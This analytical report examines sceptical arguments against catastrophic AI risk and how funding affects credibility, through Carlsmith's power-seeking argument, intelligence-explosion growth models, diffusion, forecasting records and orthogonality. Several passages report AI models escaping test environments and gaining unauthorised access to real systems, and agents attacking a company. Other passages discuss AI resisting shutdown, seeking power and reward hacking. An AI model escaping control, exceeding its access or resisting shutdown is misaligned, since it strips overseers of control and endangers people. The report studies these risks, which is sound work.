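# The case against catastrophic AI risk claims, and what advocacy funding does to the credibility of each side

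## What is claimed, who disputes it, and what has to be judged

The debate over catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether advanced AI systems could kill very large numbers of people or end human control over the world. It began among a few philosophers and computer scientists and now appears in company statements, election campaigns and presidential posts. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, warn of this risk, as do the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable systems. Other researchers, campaigners and politicians reject the warning or the laws proposed in response to it. In this report, the first group are called risk advocates and the second sceptics. Much of their dispute is about money, with each side accusing the other of saying what suits its funders or its business.

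### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of very many deaths or the breakdown of a society. Existential risk is a kind of catastrophic risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Most catastrophes would not be existential. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed even a world war with conventional weapons as "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover.

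Philosophers and lawmakers define existential risk differently. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts four kinds of existential disaster, in which humanity goes extinct early, survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in an irreparably bad form, or reaches it in good shape but later ruins its prospects. The U.S. Code limits "existential risk" to human extinction and uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that would seriously set back civilisation worldwide. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, objects to equating the catastrophe with extinction as such, because humanity will die out some day whatever anyone does, so only early extinction can count.

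California's 2025 law on the largest AI models sets a far lower bar. Its "catastrophic risk" begins at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A bad industrial accident would meet that threshold. Someone can therefore consistently think a catastrophe by California's definition is quite likely and human extinction is absurd.

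How much the difference matters depends partly on ethics. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater gap between peace and the 99% war. He saw it between the 99% war and extinction, because extinction also prevents all later generations from existing. A reader who agrees with Parfit will take even a small probability of extinction very seriously, while one who doesn't will care more about how likely the smaller disasters are.

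People on both sides of the public debate blur these terms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that Bengio used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Among the critics, they found that the AI entrepreneur Aidan Gomez treated "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" as the same thing, and that the researcher Joy Buolamwini moved between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without marking the differences.

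### Two routes to catastrophe

Misuse and accidents can happen even if an AI has no aims of its own. A model that can turn expert knowledge about pathogens into plain steps increases the number of people able to make a weapon, and cheaper gene synthesis increases it further. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues used an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than known ones. The system produced only a list of molecules, which someone would still have to make and deliver.

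Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The usual comparison is with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Most warnings about misalignment assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs about as well as humans across a wide range of tasks, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them.

California's law covers both routes to catastrophe, misuse and misalignment. It includes expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as a model that evades its developer's control. The claims about each route are separate, so refuting one does not refute the other. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people would not simply notice a murderous AI and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, but from malicious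 users. Preventing misalignment may even make the misuse problem worse, because whoever commands an obedient superhuman system would control its power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) suggests that plausibly no human can be trusted with that much power.

### The misalignment argument in six premises

The most widely used statement of the argument comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI risk, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving. The short labels in brackets are from Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the argument. By 2070, it runs:

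1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks which confer power (research, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what holding power over people would bring about. (Possibility)
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. (Incentives)
3. Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway. (Alignment Difficulty)
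4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, doing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them. (Power-Seeking)
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. (Disempowerment)
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. (Catastrophe)

Carlsmith states each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The probability of the whole is then a product:

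P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

Small changes in the probability of each premise can change the product a lot. Six premises at 60% each yield a little under 5%, and six at 70% yield nearly 12%. Carlsmith's total, which he called highly unstable, was about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% by May 2022. A sceptic can bring the total to zero by showing that one premise is false. Halving the probability of one premise would only reduce a total of 10% to 5%, which is still a large chance of ending human control.

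Premises 3 and 4 rely on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals may all pursue some of the same things, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. An AI system would resist shutdown because it couldn't achieve its goal once switched off, not because it hated anyone. Some versions of the argument add an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Carlsmith deliberately puts less weight on this, so refuting it would weaken those versions but leave his mostly intact.

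Thorstad sorts the critics by premise. Some dispute Possibility on technical grounds. Others distinguish several meanings of Disempowerment and doubt that the worst of them will happen. A few philosophers deny Catastrophe, arguing, for instance, that people who never exist lose nothing. Thorstad himself disputes premises 3 and 4. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, examined closely related premises and concluded that extreme confidence is hard to justify in either direction, a verdict that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still quotes.

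### Who disputes it, and what they want

Technical sceptics doubt the forecast of how AI will develop. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, expects AI to develop gradually while engineers improve its guardrails step by step. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public interviews down into premises, contrasts his view with that of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, and that an existential mistake allows no second attempt. If LeCun is right, the sensible policy is to fix faults as they appear, as in ordinary engineering.

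Philosophical sceptics doubt the inference that AI systems will seek power because power would be useful to them, and they want a better argument before anyone builds policy on this one. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To argue for catastrophe, he argues, an advocate also has to show that AI systems would care so little about everything else that they would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) observes that critics such as Thorstad and Gallow have found a lack of support for the claim that AI will seek power, which is different from finding it false.

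Most critics who put present harms first work in AI ethics. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would focus on misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. These critics want regulation of AI systems already in use. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as one of justice. Money partly explains the split, but *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls it simplistic to attribute all of it to money.

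The critics' central charge, that attention to extinction crowds out attention to everything else, can be checked against evidence. Swoboda and colleagues looked for this effect and mostly did not find it. In 2024, for example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, but anyone can check the bills in the public record. Later events support the critics somewhat. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which targets catastrophic risk rather than bias, misinformation or privacy, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

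Libertarian and pro-innovation critics object mainly to the proposed remedy. In *The AI factions*, a guide to the groups in US AI politics, Gage (2026) writes that the group she calls the Tech Right believes that AI will bring abundance, that regulation entrenches the biggest firms and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a leading figure and funder in this camp, also holds that arguments for existential risk offer no testable hypothesis.

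Political opponents of regulation overlap with that camp but argue more about enemies than about AI. President Donald Trump says constraints would let China overtake the United States. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, and his podcast co-hosts have suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season.

These critics disagree with one another. Gebru wants more regulation and Andreessen wants less. The abundance that the Tech Right expects nearly presupposes premise 1, which technical sceptics dispute. Nick Clegg, when he was Meta's president of global affairs, argued that AI's current problems deserve full attention. Gebru makes nearly the same point, but against the technology companies. The critics also disagree about who profits from the warnings. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that doomsday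 talk benefits technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening calls for regulation. Trump asked why the same companies would request rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". These two accounts of the companies can hardly both be right, though both could be wrong.

Sceptics therefore do not all share one conclusion, and neither do advocates. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, while OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wants to pace development and have governments coordinate it internationally.

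### Events from 2023 to 2026

- 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which academics, politicians and philanthropists signed alongside technology executives.
- 2024: California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models, and Newsom vetoed it, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised models.
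- 2025: Sacks attacked what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a well-funded network that in his telling includes former Biden officials.
- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, an attempt, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, to write into law the advice of a working group he had convened after the veto.
- Summer 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models of theirs had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.
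- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher, said he was resigning from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", in posts that reached over 100 million people overnight and that he denied were a marketing stunt, as Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) relates.
- 12–13 September 2026: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development, and Altman seconded him.
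- 14 September 2026: Trump posted that AI "taking over the World" and "destroying Humanity" is a "HOAX", in a series of messages that ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports.
- 3 November 2026: The US midterm elections gave AI political money its first general-election test, with committees spending both for and against stricter rules.

### Three questions

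Public argument about these events runs three questions together: whether the claim is true, whether the speaker is reliable, and whether the campaign worked.

Amodei's essay shows the difference between whether a warning is true, whether to believe it on the speaker's word, and whether it persuades people. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents, like the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Whether that is true depends on what such agents can do and how well people defend their networks, not on Amodei's shareholding. Readers deciding whether to take his word for it have to consider both that he can see models outsiders cannot, and that he runs a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Polls, votes and statutes are the evidence for whether the essay moved anyone. None of these answers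 settles the others, since a speaker with a great deal to gain may be right, and a false warning may decide an election.

Both sides mix the question of whether AI is dangerous with the question of who says so. Trump answered a claim about machines with a remark about the motives of chief executives. Sanders argued from the speakers to the danger, offering as grounds for alarm that "the very people building this technology" admit it. Both arguments have some value, because readers who cannot check a claim themselves have to rely partly on the speaker's position and incentives. But these are evidence about how much to trust the speaker, and they have to be weighed against whatever direct evidence exists for or against the claim.

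The next two sections cover whether the claim is true, first whether AI will become powerful enough soon enough for the claim to hold, and then whether people can keep powerful AI under control. The section on the libertarian and pro-innovation case covers whether regulation would be the right response even if the danger is real. The three sections after that cover reliability, including how each side makes its case, who pays whom, and how much a funding link should change a reader's belief. The two sections before the conclusion cover effects on audiences and policy.

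## Testing the argument that AI will not become powerful enough, or not quickly enough

People who doubt that AI will become dangerously powerful disagree about what will limit it. Thorstad, who also disputes that AI systems would seek power, doubts that AI could improve itself explosively. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may improve a great deal, but expect its effects on the world to take decades. Others expect the methods behind today's systems to stop improving. Events since 2025 count heavily against the last view and much less against the other two.

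### Whether AI could improve itself explosively

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to 1966, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine cleverer than any human could design a still cleverer one. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. But he rejects the growth an explosion would then require, with self-improving systems getting more intelligent faster and faster until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

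Exponential growth would hardly be enough for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Bostrom published a much steeper model in 2014. Its first doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold gain needs only 17.9, and by month 18 the curve has shot up without limit. Thorstad compares such curves with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model implied an infinite population by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. In an online discussion, Thorstad adds that the only alternative to sustained growth would be one or a few sudden leaps, which he thinks are harder to defend.

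He expects several things to slow the growth. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. US regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, from 1971 to 2014, but by the end the same rate of progress took eighteen times as much research. Bottlenecks also slow growth. If AI sped up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the remaining tenth not at all, the whole process would run at most ten times as fast. Chip factories, mines and power supplies take time to build, and the transistors in the best chips are already about ten atoms across.

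Thorstad's last reason is that extra computing power produces less than proportional gains in intelligence. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements. How much this matters depends on the scale used to measure improvement. Chess players use Elo ratings, on which every 400 extra points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning, which matter to anyone playing against the machine.

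### A growth calculation

A small calculation shows how much depends on the returns to research. Suppose AI systems do the research, and each doubling of their capability doubles the research effort they supply. Suppose also that each doubling takes *d* times as much effort as the one before, because the easy ideas have gone. Then:

time for the next doubling = (*d* ÷ 2) × time for the last doubling

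If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are:

| *d* | Each doubling takes | Time to grow a thousandfold (ten doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.7 times as long as the last | 3.2 years |
| 2.0 | as long as the last | 10 years |
| 2.6 | 1.3 times as long as the last | 43 years |

The rows differ only in *d*, which measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. With *d* at 1.4, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many fit within 40 months, so capability becomes infinite on paper. Capability also keeps growing with *d* at 2.6, but more and more slowly.

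The chip figures put *d* at roughly 1.14, far below 2. Effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years, or 21 to 22 doublings, which is about 14% more effort per doubling. Thorstad uses this statistic against the singularity, but it implies that one would occur if doubling the hardware also doubled the research that AI could do. Doubling the hardware probably wouldn't do that, so his point about less than proportional gains is the stronger objection here than his point about ideas. Even so, growth would slow only if each doubling of hardware added less than about 14% to AI's research output.

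Bottlenecks make a bigger difference. If *d* stays at 1.4 but a tenth of the research remains at human speed, a thousandfold gain takes nearly ten years instead of three. Each doubling from the fifth onwards takes longer than the one before, so there is no singularity. But the first four doublings, which make AI sixteen times as capable, still take only about three years. That gain might be enough for Carlsmith's argument, which doesn't depend on an explosion.

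Thorstad commends attempts to argue for existential risk without the singularity. He also complains, in Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that people retreat to weaker versions of the singularity hypothesis when challenged. That complaint is fair when someone retreats to the weaker claim but still draws the stronger conclusion, though it doesn't apply to people who only ever made the weaker claim.

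One possible bottleneck is the time experiments take. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher whose intelligence helps in choosing which hypothesis to test but can't shorten the test. In this model, an agent that always picks the best hypothesis can be at most ten times as fast as one that does so a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random, however hard the problem. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, also ran simulations in which a physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. Even the agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk assumed the fixed test times, so the simulations show what such a limit would imply but don't measure how strong it is in practice. He also accepts that the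 limit is weaker for purely digital work. This exception is important because writing and testing AI software is largely digital, although large experiments still need chips and power.

### Whether the effects will arrive slowly

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would hold even if they were wrong about self-improvement. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. It distinguishes the invention of methods, such as large language models, from the building of products and from diffusion, the gradual spread of those products through society. It argues that harms and benefits come mainly from use, so a sudden advance in the laboratory need not cause a sudden change outside it.

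Different things limit the speed of each stage. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took over two decades because each round of learning had to be safe on real roads. A sepsis-detection tool from the health software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Counting users can also make adoption look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

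In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They expect capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, but they think people can still decide what AI systems have access to, and that slow diffusion gives institutions time to make those decisions. They also doubt that "superintelligence" is a useful idea, because people working with AI can use whatever the AI can do.

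*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most careful. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided anything. In the project's scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent, and the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and use their own newest models immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, so they have no answer to the objection on that point.

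On limits to the speed of AI progress, the AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Self-driving cars may have taken decades because their software learned inefficiently from its data, and better software could learn faster. The group also thinks questions about the meaning of intelligence matter only in close cases. It may be unclear whether a long thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet is obviously bigger than both. Continuous progress can also be fast. *AI is not normal technology* makes a related point about history, that we would see gradual effects at first whether or not AI later turned out to be exceptional.

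These replies are strongest on catastrophe and weakest on the economy. Hospitals' caution may delay the benefits of AI for years, but it restrains neither a single user who wants to make a weapon nor a model inside the company that built it. In the break-outs that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026, the harm came before any ordinary customer had adopted anything. These cases don't fit well with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the risks lie mainly in deployment.

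Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they told readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 that this was not evidence for it. They called the thesis "a very weak claim" about the long chain of causes between a more capable model and its effects on society. They also wrote that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. That November, they and the *AI 2027* team published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. The *AI 2027* team still expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor still expected gradual, year-on-year gains.

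In 2026 Narayanan commented on a chart from Anthropic showing how much of the company's research AI was automating. He denied that automating tasks amounts to faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion. He argued that people would still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify, and that this would keep them in control. But he made an exception for "full RSI", recursive self-improvement in which AI runs the whole cycle of building its successor without people. In that case, he wrote, people could lose control, and he thought regulators should target that closed loop rather than computing power. This concedes part of the other side's argument, although he doesn't think Anthropic's chart shows that such a loop is close.

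*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation to study the bottlenecks. It describes advanced AI as transformative and calls for "dramatic institutional change" to prepare for it, so citing it as saying there is nothing to worry about is a misreading.

### Whether current methods will stall

The argument that progress will stall starts from scaling laws. As developers add data, computing power and model size, a language model's errors fall along a power law, so each further improvement of the same size takes a multiple of the resources used for the last, and developers can't multiply their spending forever. Thorstad adds that even most researchers who study these laws doubt that current growth will continue. Narayanan and Kapoor raised a different worry, that the field crowds around popular ideas. One design, the transformer,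 has dominated for most of a decade despite well-known limitations.

The reply is that developers have several sources of progress. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk, named four: training on more data, reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers), letting models compute for longer before answering, and software that lets models act as agents. He predicted that all four would keep working through 2028. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they have so far.

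Todd also explains why steady progress is easy to mistake for a stall. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% is about as large an advance as going from 10% to 20%. An observer who sees a score rise by two points and expects two more next year will guess far too low.

### What forecasters expected and what happened

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political events, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only a little. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Some of the clearest misses concerned the end of 2026:

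| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
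| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd has spent years arguing that powerful AI may come soon, so this conclusion suits him. But he also reports the one forecast on which he may have been too optimistic. His median forecast was $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, and he says the outcome is within the range he gave. Readers can check most of his figures against public results.

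People who followed AI closely enough to answer forecasting surveys did reasonably well in 2025, so "almost everyone" is still too strong for that year alone. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median survey respondent predicted 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were fairly close on two tests of software and computer use, but too low by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also found that forecasters were about right on benchmarks for 2025, but too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The large errors came in 2026, especially in mathematics.

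In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, called the forecast "pure fantasy". In November 2026, about 28 years before the survey's median date, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof was verified by the community around Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

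Mowshowitz quotes a wider conclusion from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest risk advocates. Yudkowsky says people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign, whereas after earlier results one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything it can definitely test, including making better AI.

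It is uncertain how far that carries over to other fields. A computer can check a proof without a laboratory, a customer or a regulator, so the limits that Luuk, Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weakest in mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

Direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is more mixed. In 2026 the *AI 2027* team reported that overall progress was running at about 65% of the speed in their scenario. A post on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the team's own estimate, the speed-up in AI research had reached only 17% of what they had predicted by then. An explosion depends most on this part of their forecast. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, Anthropic wrote more recently in the document for its planned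 share sale that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. This statement is not a measurement, and a company has legal reasons to list possible risks in such a document, but it does make it harder to assume that the acceleration will end early.

Optimists and risk advocates have also made wrong predictions, and the same test applies to them. By 4 September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions about AI and counted four as misses. Among them were Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't establish anyone's error rate, but they do show a common mistake, which is to predict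 a capability and assume that its effects will follow immediately. Hinton has admitted his error, and Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, writes that AI has made workers more productive without eliminating their jobs.

Programming is an especially clear case. By Narayanan's account, many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, so Amodei's forecast about the capability came true, but late. Software companies still need engineers, however, and release new versions only moderately faster, which is less change than many people expected.

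### Which capability arguments survive

The claim that current methods were about to stall was wrong for 2025 and 2026, and so was the claim that they couldn't produce important new mathematics. A sceptic can still argue that progress will stall later, but needs a reason that would not also have predicted a stall in 2025. Thorstad's case against an explosion has held up better, because nobody has yet observed the sustained acceleration he doubts, and the 17% figure supports his view. But he did not argue that AI would stay weak, and the 2026 results suggest that AI can become very capable without an explosion.

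The argument that AI will diffuse slowly holds up, with a qualification. As Todd accepts, AI has had no large effects on GDP or employment, which is what he and most other forecasters expected. But it has spread somewhat faster than they expected. By the end of 2025, it was assisting with 5.7% of work tasks, while most had predicted 4%. Slow economic effects are also compatible with Carlsmith's first premise, which has a deadline of 2070. If AI takes three or four decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, it will still meet that deadline. Slow diffusion is therefore a good argument against expecting catastrophe soon, but a very weak one against expecting it within a lifetime.

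Physical limits also remain wherever progress requires building factories or testing drugs on patients. They give less protection against attacks on computer networks, because that work is entirely digital.

The gap between capability and power may be the sceptics' best remaining point. An AI that can prove theorems does not necessarily control a power grid or an army. Thorstad argues that anyone who gives up the singularity has to explain how ordinary abilities such as hacking, making money and influencing people could add up to an existential catastrophe. He notes that even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short. This makes claims of extinction hard to support, but it does not weaken claims of catastrophe short of extinction, since such a war would kill enormous numbers of people. The next section covers whether a capable system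 would use its abilities against the people in charge of it.

### How to check a capability forecast

Checking a forecast from a sceptic or an advocate requires a record of what the person predicted, by when, and what happened. The record should quote the person's own words where possible and separate predictions about what AI will be able to do from predictions about what it will change.

| Who predicted it | What they predicted | By when | Result by late 2026 |
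|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (median) | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | Happened in 2026 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI transforms the economy only slowly | Over decades | No large effect so far, but too early to settle |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI does not meaningfully outperform trained people at political forecasting | No date | Holding in mid-2026, but the gap was closing |
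| Hinton | AI makes radiologists obsolete | 2021 | Did not happen |

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction is useful to watch because both sides can measure it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* puts superforecasters ahead of every AI system on a public forecasting test, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake in the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* rates the AI systems much more highly. It also put the best humans ahead in July 2026, but expected AI to catch up in about six months. If AI systems go on to clearly beat trained teams, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong on a prediction they chose themselves.

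A prediction with no date can still be tested if the person making it says what would change their mind. According to a participant in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. People will disagree about whether today's agents qualify, so it is best to define "worked" before looking at the results. If someone can name neither a date nor an observation that would count against their claim, it can't be tested against the record, and their confidence doesn't make it more credible.

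## Testing the argument that powerful AI can be kept under control

A capable AI system threatens people only if it pursues something they don't want and they fail to stop it. Sceptics doubt both conditions. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon question whether a superintelligent system would stick to a foolish goal, and the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope question whether training would give it a harmful one. Marc Andreessen complains that nobody can test the claim that AI is dangerous. Other sceptics expect people to notice the danger and step in. Much evidence has also come from AI agents at work since summer 2026, and the two sides interpret it very differently.

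### Whether a superintelligence would keep a foolish goal

In a well-known thought experiment of Bostrom's, a superintelligent AI has the sole goal of making paperclips and turns everything into them, people included. The story relies on what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument for existential risk to two premises:

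1. AI may well become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human mental abilities and more, including thinking about what is worth doing. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that someone else has set. If the meaning changes, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

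Müller and Cannon's example is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary superintelligent version of a program that plays the board game Go. Risk advocates suppose that such a system could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they also suppose that it would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no reason why its reasoning would have that limit. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who must keep deciding which battles are worth fighting. They argue that a system that can reason about its own power supply, and not just the board, is thinking like the general, so it should be able to question its goal too.

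The mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that an AI could question its goal, but thinks it would rarely have a reason to change it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he imagines a paperclip-maximising AI considering whether to protect ecosystems instead. It can only compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. It would switch only if that served its old goal, for instance if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it complied. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo+++ could understand "killing all humans is bad" and reject it as false, because "bad" would mean nothing to it except fewer wins.

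This reply assumes that the system has no standard beyond its own goal. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone wants, a superintelligence might discover them, and Häggström admits that this leaves some questions open. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that knowing the moral facts would not be enough to make it act on them. A person can write excellent papers on ethics without being motivated to follow them. Some philosophers deny that such a person makes genuine moral judgements, because they think these always motivate. Dung replies that a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then killed everyone would not be making genuine moral judgements either, but would be no less dangerous.

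Dung says that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that a system can't acquire certain abilities without also having certain goals. Results from reinforcement learning so far suggest otherwise, because game-playing systems have become very good at earning high scores through pointless behaviour, such as moving in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks while rewarding arbitrary behaviour.

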